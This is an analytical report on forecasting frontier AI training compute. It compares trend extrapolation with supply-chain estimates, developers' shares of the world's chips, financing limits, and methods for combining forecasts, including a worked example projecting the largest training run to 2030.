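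The estimate also suggests that a forecast by You may have been a little too cautious. He told Transformer in late 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, but Astra's chips would have reached that total in just under four months in 16-bit arithmetic, or two in 8-bit.

The next run could be considerably larger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer. At 16-bit precision, 400,000 chips of the same speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months.

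### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

In early December 2026, Anthropic gave a rare training-compute figure for its own models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the company as stating that most of its frontier models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. An Anthropic employee confirmed on social media that the figure includes post-training.

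The trend line for the largest training run passed 10²⁶ FLOP in the spring of 2024. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than that amount, which is also the threshold in California's SB 53, so they are about two years or more behind the trend. Some of them were still among the most capable models in the world when they came out.

Anthropic's statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, as Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training compute, pointed out in a reply to backslashN. The company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions. An outside guess in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Mythos 5 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a level the fourfold trend line reached in March 2026. The same post forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model of 2028. That is 15 times as much, or nearly fourfold growth a year, which is close to the lower trend line.

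Even before 2026, the most capable models were no longer always the largest. Epoch AI found that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Critics found Grok 4 no better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, co-author of the 2022 forecast that limits on money and chips would soon end the old trend, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result."

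Forecasters predicting the largest run can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone who uses the forecast to predict what AI will be able to do or to decide which models a law should cover.

### Estimates made from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

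Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 10²⁴. An error of a factor of 2.2 hardly matters over a decade, but it equals only seven months of growth when compute grows fourfold per year.

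The benchmark method's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Epoch AI put Grok 4's cost at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. At Grok 4's compute per dollar, GPT-4.5 would have used somewhat less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the $200 million in Epoch AI's example would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the benchmark estimate.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores are likely to be too low when a developer uses a lot of compute and gets poor results, and can be too high when a model has unusually good algorithms. The method therefore cannot show whether a developer wasted compute or found a way to do without it, which was the main uncertainty about the models of 2025.

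Many important models have no training compute estimate. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it gave no estimate for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It does not estimate reasoning models' training compute from benchmark scores, because these models also use extra compute when answering questions. Another 22 models might have been above the threshold. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

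These gaps make some forecasts almost impossible to score. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The projection covers only publicly known models and was built from those with compute estimates. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10²⁶, the median looks too high, but a low count could also mean that developers had stopped publishing the information Epoch AI needs.

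### Whether any model had clearly passed GPT-4.5 by early 2026

In February 2026, when it graded AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's table appears to contradict this, since Grok 3 came out ten days before GPT-4.5 and its estimated training compute is seven times as large. But if GPT-4.5 cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4, the two were similar in size, and the AI Futures Project's guess is consistent with everything Epoch AI has published about xAI's models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large GPT-4.5 was.

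*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that developers did not release notably larger models until late 2025, and names Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the likely examples. It suggests that they were sized for pretraining with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, followed by a comparable amount of post-training. At the upper end, pretraining and post-training together would use about twice Grok 4's total compute.

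On the public evidence, no training run had clearly passed GPT-4.5 in compute by early 2026, though Grok 4 was probably a little larger and Gemini 3 Pro may also have passed it. Anthropic's statement makes it less likely that Opus 4.5 did. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov inferred from the statement that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the largest run hardly grew between February 2025 and early 2026, the trend line was briefly too high by a factor of four or five. GPT-6 Astra then closed at least part of that gap. The trend would therefore have looked much less accurate just before a large release than just after it.

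### Final runs as a share of research spending

A developer can change the size of its final training runs without buying more chips, because those runs use only a small share of its research compute. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based the $5 billion estimate on spending figures from the news outlet The Information. Those figures appear to include $1 billion for one year's share of the cost of research hardware, and Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spreads this cost over two years. If OpenAI spreads it over four years, the total is $7 billion, and the final runs' share falls from about 10 percent to about 7 percent.

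Denain and Wu used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before their stock-market listings in January 2026. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research compute over a year, and Z.ai reported $216 million. Denain and Wu compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later, because developers pay for a model some months before releasing it.

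MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent is about twice the other two companies' shares, but it depends on Denain and Wu's rough estimate that training the video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, which is somewhat too low because they could not subtract the research that went into Hailuo. They had expected smaller companies to spend a larger share on final runs, since a follower can copy what works and skip many experiments, but three companies are too few to test this.

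The small share of research compute that goes to the largest runs helps explain how GPT-5 could be smaller than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's research budget grew by 80 percent. It also means that a company could double its largest run by moving a tenth of its research compute away from experiments, and outsiders would be unlikely to predict such a decision.

### Forecasting total compute instead

A developer's total compute is easier to predict than the compute of a single training run. It depends on contracts and data centers that take years to arrange, and it doesn't jump or fall with each release. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in 2025, even though it released a flagship model that year with less training compute than the one before. AI 2027's forecast of that total had an error ratio of 0.9, while its forecasts of individual training runs were far too high. Forecasts of total compute have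 also become easier to check, because since September 2026 Epoch AI has published estimates of the compute that five leading developers use.

Total compute also avoids a problem of definition that Epoch AI raised in its article on GPT-5. When a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's, but the developer's total includes both.

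This measure includes the chips that serve customers, which contribute little to the next model. Research compute would be a better guide to progress, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. But few companies publish their research compute. Denain and Wu hope to learn more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic list their shares.

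Regulators cannot use either total in place of the size of a single run, because the AI Act and SB 53 set their thresholds by model. A forecaster can still start from total compute and estimate the fraction that goes into one run, as AI 2027 did, but should give that fraction a wide range. In the three companies' figures, final runs took between 7 and 23 percent of research spending, depending on the company and the accounting. Someone who knew a developer's research budget exactly would still be uncertain by a factor of three about the combined spending on its final runs, and more uncertain about the largest one.

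## How much of the world's chips one developer can use for training

A developer's total compute equals the world's operating AI compute multiplied by the developer's share of it. In 2025 OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's stock tripled, so its share grew by about a third. No share can grow forever, so a forecaster who starts from chip production has to estimate how large one can get. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's operating compute.

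### Converting gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into computing capacity by working out how much a megawatt supports.

An H100 and its part of the server draw 1,275 watts. Networking and other equipment add about 14 percent, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts in all but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of them provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI rents chips for several years at a time and therefore uses a mix of generations. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. At the end of 2025 that meant about three chips of the H100's generation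 for every two Blackwells, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI also allows for OpenAI's true capacity being slightly higher than the published figure:

1,950 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

OpenAI's older A100s do less computing per watt. With them, the full model gives 1.74 million, and the 90 percent interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

If OpenAI meant the power used by whole data centers, including cooling, it would have had just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10 percent chance, partly because OpenAI's spending supports the higher number. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at that year's rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100e by December. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power implies 384,000 and spending implies 506,000. Dean's figure of 460,000 in the AI 2027 forecast lies between them.

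The evidence on other developers is weaker. Anthropic's total rests on an OpenAI memo to investors that put its rival at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the 3.4 million H100e that Google probably had running and estimates DeepMind's part. Google has disclosed that its cloud business used about half of its AI compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the rest:

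0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates and each developer's share of the 16 million H100e that were operating, assuming chips take one quarter to install.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
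| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

### Chips sold but not yet running

The delay between sale and use matters because the stock grows fast. When the number of chips sold triples every year, a three-month delay means that about a quarter of them are not yet running. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's share was 15 percent.

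With a delay of two quarters for every company, the share of all five developers rises to about 5.6 million of 12 million H100e, or 47 percent. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million would give 51 percent, but the 6.1 million includes Epoch AI's figures for DeepMind and Meta, which assume a delay of only about one quarter. The result still supports You's conclusion that the five used less than half, but only narrowly.

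Few companies disclose how long installation takes. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months in the spring of 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. The delay between a recorded sale and use can be longer than installation, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker takes delivery, before any cloud company has the chip. Overheating racks also delayed many GB200s by months in early 2025.

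Applying a typical delay to every chip can also mislead. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year before starting work and the rest start at once. If the total stock sold grows from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e over a year, about 11 million are running at the end of it. A forecaster who assumed a one-year delay for every chip would count only 6.7 million and greatly overestimate each developer's share.

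Much of the remaining compute belongs to companies that compete with the developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend posts and videos. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips and rent from cloud companies.

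### How long a share can keep growing

You illustrates the limit with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they hold 20 percent, their compute quadruples every year and the world's triples. After *t* years, their share is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. The table also includes a version in which the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the growth rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales since 2024.

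| Years | World triples each year | World grows 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | more than all |
| 5 | 84% | more than all |

Two companies are unlikely to get anywhere near all the chips, since other users have signed long contracts and Google and Meta need much of what they own. If half is the most that two companies can get, they reach it in a little over three years if the world's compute triples each year, and in just under two years if it grows 2.5 times each year.

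Until then, they can grow faster than chip production by taking over capacity that others would have used. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that xAI had used. That gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100e without any increase in chip production. Once the share stops rising, the two companies' compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

Chipmakers could in principle speed up to match them. To keep the developers' growth at four times a year, the world's stock would also have to grow fourfold. By Epoch AI's estimate, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, so annual spending would have to rise by a factor of

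4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

AI companies and their suppliers may spend about $1 trillion on chips and data centers in 2027. If spending kept growing at the same rate, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Josh You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up the whole economy.

A single training run has more room to grow than a company does. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used about 0.25 percent of the operations that the world's chips running at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's compute 2.5-fold, that fraction doubles annually and reaches 8 percent after five years. A developer with a quarter of the world's chips would then need all of them for four months to complete one run. Training compute could therefore keep growing faster than supply until about 2030, but by then a run would leave the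 developer no chips for customers or experiments until it finished.

### Compute spending in 2026

More recent data suggest that the leading developers' shares are still rising. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to November 2026 estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

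Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because prices change. Rental prices rose in 2026. If they had fallen as fast as chips improved, four times the spending would buy about six times the compute. From October, Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That is $4.50 an hour for each H100e, about three times what a customer paid on a three-year contract in August 2025. At SpaceX's price, $10 billion would rent 1 million H100e for a quarter, compared with 2.3 million at $2 an hour, which is about twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

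Forecasts of power capacity avoid this problem. In May, outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. You calculated that this would again mean about four times as much compute, since newer chips do more per watt. Together they would then have almost 12 million H100e. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold, about 42 million will be operating worldwide, and their share will have risen from 18 to 28 percent in a year. OpenAI itself forecasts slower growth. It expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5 times a year from 2025, after two years of tripling.

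Only part of the new capacity goes to training. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or some 900,000 H100e, for research and development in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens is growing three to four times a year and demand about ten times. If serving customers took two-thirds of a developer's compute instead of half, a fourfold increase in the total would leave only 2.7 times as much for research, and a forecast that assumed training compute grew as fast as the total would be too high.

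### The largest single site

A developer also needs enough chips close together, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. If the 1.5 million H100e of Colossus 2, the largest known data center, ran for 100 days at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, they could perform

1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is ten times Grok 4's training compute and within the 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend implies for December 2026. The site could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The number of chips at one site therefore does not yet prevent a developer from keeping up with the trend. However, SpaceXAI may not have the whole site to itself, because Anthropic's agreement also covers part of Colossus 2.

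Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. A 100-day run there would reach 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.6 × 10²⁸ in 8-bit. Lee projected that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

The largest site would grow about 2.2 times a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, at most half the pace of training compute. If the trend in training compute continues, it will reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by January 2028. A developer at Hyperion could reach the lower figure by using 8-bit arithmetic or training for a month longer. Reaching the higher figure would require both of these and further measures.

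Construction may also go faster than forecasters assume. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. In the newer forecast, a very large part of the site is running about two years earlier.

Training can also span several sites, as Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 estimate of the largest run that power supplies would allow. All the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025, across all sites, could have performed 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, only slightly more than Colossus 2 alone can now perform in that time. Links between sites are slower than links within one, so a multi-site run needs very good connections or a training method that requires less communication. Site size therefore limits a run less strictly than the number of chips a developer can use.

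### Nesov's case for a slowdown before 2030

Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that a shortage of money would end the current growth before a shortage of chips did. He compared the clusters used for the largest training runs. GPT-4's cluster had about 24,000 A100s in 2022. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 and about 160 times the computing speed of GPT-4's cluster. That is growth of 3.55 times a year.

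The cost of such a cluster had been rising 2.35-fold a year, to between $22 billion and $28 billion for Abilene. At that pace, a cluster would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov found the 2028 figure just about plausible, but he thought no company would pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become far more useful by then. He estimated from the largest technology companies that a merely useful product can earn on the order of $100 billion a year.

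Nesov calculates that clusters would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Once budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

Some readers objected that cheaper chips would stretch the same budget, because Nvidia's profit margin makes up so much of the price. Nesov replied that removing the whole margin would save at most 60 percent of a cluster's cost, and only once. That is worth less than three years of growth at the slower rate. In the same discussion, another forecaster started from factories instead of budgets and expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold after 2028. Nesov allowed for budgets growing slightly, by 1.1 times a year. The two then agreed on almost the same rate:

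1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55 times a year

Both rates assume that AI does not transform the economy. Each forecaster chose round numbers after seeing the other's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It does show that if spending levelled off, chip factories would also expand more slowly.

Nesov's projection from 2026 puts the slowdown a little later. In it, the largest pre-training run keeps growing almost fourfold a year until 2029, when it reaches 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Growth then slows to a factor of 1.7 a year, which brings the largest run to 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2031.

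### Revenue and debt

Revenue has grown much faster than Nesov's benchmark implies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic alone had reportedly reached $65 billion. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, about twice what it spent on compute.

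These figures allow a rough estimate of the revenue a developer would need to afford the $770 billion cluster. The cluster would cost about $154 billion a year if paid for over five years. If training took half of the developer's compute, and revenue were still twice the compute bill, the developer would need about $600 billion a year in revenue. Anthropic would reach that in late 2029 if its revenue doubled every year from July 2026, and in early 2032 if it grew by 50 percent a year. Whether training slows before 2030 therefore depends heavily on whether revenue keeps at least doubling each year.

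Developers can build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's chips and data centers, much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Separate companies own the equipment, rent it to Anthropic, and use the rent to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term.

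Broadcom and its lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for leading developers through 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, so the plan would require at least $760 billion. That is close to the sum Nesov doubted anyone would spend on a single cluster in 2030. The plan does not refute him, because it covers several developers and much of the capacity would serve customers. But it shows that lenders are considering sums of that size two years earlier than his trend required.

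Such borrowing also makes developers more vulnerable if growth slows. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, more than eight years of revenue at July's rate. About $417 billion is for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, some of which last up to 20 years. Only $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, although Anthropic can still sign more contracts. Epoch AI found in June that investment by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would require more borrowing.

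You and Bye do not expect revenue to triple every year for long, because in about six years it would equal the world economy. The 2026 jump came largely from AI agents that write software, and growth could slow once most likely customers have them, as OpenAI's growth did after the first rush to ChatGPT. More capable models could instead prolong the growth by opening new markets. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, which may be an early sign of slower growth or noise in the reported figures.

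## Whether combining the two methods improves the forecast

A forecaster who has both a trend line and a supply-chain estimate can combine them in three ways. The first is to take the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product. The second is to treat supply as a ceiling and use the lower figure. The third is to build a chained model by splitting training compute into inputs, such as the number of chips and a developer's share of them, extending the trend in each, and capping an input once it reaches a limit set by production or budgets.

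Averaging the two methods requires a supply estimate of the training run a developer is expected to carry out, while the ceiling rule uses the largest run a developer could carry out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that chip production could allow 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, while existing growth rates imply 10,000 times. Under the ceiling rule, the forecast is 10,000 times, because the trend stays below the supply limit. Taking the geometric mean would wrongly treat that limit as an expected run and give about 32,000 times.

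### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the largest training run completed by July 2030. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. Growth of 4.5 times a year for five years gives 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the growth rate is between 3.6 and 5.6 times a year, the range is 3 × 10²⁹ to 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each range in this example is meant to have an 80 percent chance of including the outcome.

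For the supply estimate, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected installed computing power to grow 2.3 times a year, which would bring the total to about 450 million by the end of 2029. At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform 5.7 × 10³⁰ operations in a year. Suppose the leading developer has 25 percent of them and puts 5 percent of its annual compute into its largest run. (OpenAI's recent split was about half for research, and roughly a tenth of that for final runs.) Then the expected run is

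5.7 × 10³⁰ × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The estimate could be off by a factor of about 3 either way, a range of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹, because chip growth, the developer's share and the portion used for one run are all uncertain.

The average of the two forecasts is 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is unlikely under both because it is above the whole supply range and below the whole trend range. If the forecasts' errors were independent, the usual formula would give the average a range of 1.2 × 10²⁹ to 5.6 × 10²⁹, narrower than that of either forecast. That would be too narrow, since two ranges that do not overlap are a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Giving each forecast a 50% chance of being right produces a more realistic range, from about 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰.

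For the ceiling rule, suppose the developer could use all its chips on one run for six months. The limit is then

5.7 × 10³⁰ × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The supply limit is a little lower than the trend, so it becomes the forecast. Strictly, the forecast should be lower still, because either the trend or the limit could turn out low, and the smaller of the two determines the outcome. If both are uncertain by a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, the median is about 5 × 10²⁹ and the range is 2 × 10²⁹ to 1.2 × 10³⁰.

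The chained model starts by splitting the trend into its causes:

4.5 ≈ 2.3 × 1.33 × 1.47

The first factor is growth in the world's chips. The second is growth in the leading developer's share, which for OpenAI was about a third in 2025. The last is what remains: growth in the portion of a developer's annual compute that goes into one run. On the trend line, the largest run of July 2026 would have taken about 10 percent of OpenAI's compute for a year. The model lets the developer's share rise to 25 percent of the world's chips, and the portion for one run to 25 percent of the developer's compute, which is half of its chips for six months. Both reach their caps by July 2029, and for July 2030 the model gives

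5.7 × 10³⁰ × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The range is 1.2 × 10²⁹ to 1.1 × 10³⁰, assuming the same uncertainty as the supply estimate. The table repeats the calculation for earlier years, using the same path for the developer's share.

| Largest run by July | Trend (FLOP) | Supply estimate | Average | Ceiling rule | Chained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
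| 2028 | 4.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

Until 2028 no limit has any effect, so the ceiling rule and the chained model follow the trend, while the average is about half as high. The chained model drops below the trend in 2029, when the developer's share stops rising, and the ceiling rule does so in early 2030. If developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling would double and the ceiling rule would drop below the trend about a year later, because the trend roughly doubles each year relative to the capacity of the world's chips.

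The choice of rule therefore matters less for a 2027 forecast than the choice of supply estimate. It matters more for 2030, and that forecast depends heavily on the caps, which are guesses about what companies will be willing to do.

### Research on combining forecasts

The case for averaging comes from other fields. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger combined two statistical forecasts of 1953 airline passenger traffic and found that the average was more accurate than either. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews later research and concludes that combining forecasts improves accuracy on average.

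Bates and Granger also worked out the best weights for two forecasts that are right on average. If their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the first forecast should get the weight

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The second gets the rest. When both forecasts have the same typical error σ, each gets half, and the typical error of the average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

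If the two methods' errors are independent, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 29 percent. The reduction is 13 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and less than 3 percent if the correlation is 0.9.

Averaging two forecasts cancels some of their error only when one is too high and the other too low. If one forecast is half the outcome and the other is double, their average on a logarithmic scale is right. If one is twice the outcome and the other eight times, the average is four times the outcome, which is more accurate than the worse forecast but less accurate than the better one. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome, because forecasters tend to use the same information and similar methods.

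Equal weights are hard to beat in practice. In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which covered 1,001 data series, a simple average outperformed the individual methods. In the fourth, decades later, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, against competitors that included machine-learning methods. Forecasters have to estimate more elaborate weights from past errors, and mistakes in those estimates can cancel the theoretical gain. Few past forecasts of training compute exist, so precise weights would have little basis.

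It can help to correct forecasts both before and after combining them. Bates and Granger's procedure, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarizes it, starts by checking each forecast for bias and correcting it. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) returns to the airline example and finds that the combined forecast's errors persisted, with a correlation of about 54 percent from one month to the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast improved it. Errors in compute forecasts may persist too, since a forecaster who underestimates a building boom one year can easily do so again the next.

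### Tests on energy technology

Forecasting the cost of solar panels, wind turbines and other energy technologies is a closer comparison to forecasting chip production than airline traffic is, because energy forecasters also choose between extending a trend and asking people who know the industry.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from experts and from statistical models with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. The models extrapolated past trends, using either time or the amount of the technology installed. Their ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that both methods predicted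 costs that were too high for five of the six. Averaging the two forecasts would have left most of that error.

The test covered few technologies and at most ten years, and the paper reporting it warns against concluding that models usually beat experts. The result also does not apply directly to compute, because an expert's estimate of a future cost is a judgment, while a supply-chain model adds up wafers and packaging lines. Engineering estimates, which build up a cost from a technology's parts, are closer to supply-chain models. *How are future energy technology costs estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reviews them alongside trends and expert judgment. It warns that material shortages could stop costs from falling as they did in the past, which is the same reason for adding a supply ceiling to a compute trend.

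Knowing a cause of progress does not always improve a forecast much. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production, did best, but a version of Moore's law that uses only the passage of time did nearly as well.

Combining the two methods can work well if forecasters ask experts for something they can judge reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much those components had to be customized for each site, then used past data to convert the answers into rates of cost reduction. For solar thermal plants, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. Compute forecasters could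 similarly ask chip analysts about packaging yields or the memory in next year's chips, and take the growth of training runs from data.

### How far the errors are linked

Supply-chain models of AI chips also depend partly on trends. Both the AI 2027 compute forecast and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of chip production relied on past improvement in chips and on recent or announced expansion rates. If progress in chip design slowed, both these supply estimates and forecasts extrapolated from the trend in training runs would be too high.

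Both methods also depend on the same spending. When AI companies earn more than expected, they can pay for larger training runs, and chipmakers add capacity to meet their orders. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Earlier, the tournament forecasts of training costs in 2022 and many of the packaging forecasts of 2023 were too low for similar reasons. If investors suddenly lost confidence, both methods would forecast too much compute.

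The two forecasts are only partly linked, however. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing power while it was under way. A shortage of memory or wafers can therefore make a forecast of world supply much too high without preventing any developer from staying on the trend. As runs take up a larger share of the world's chips, a shortage will affect both forecasts.

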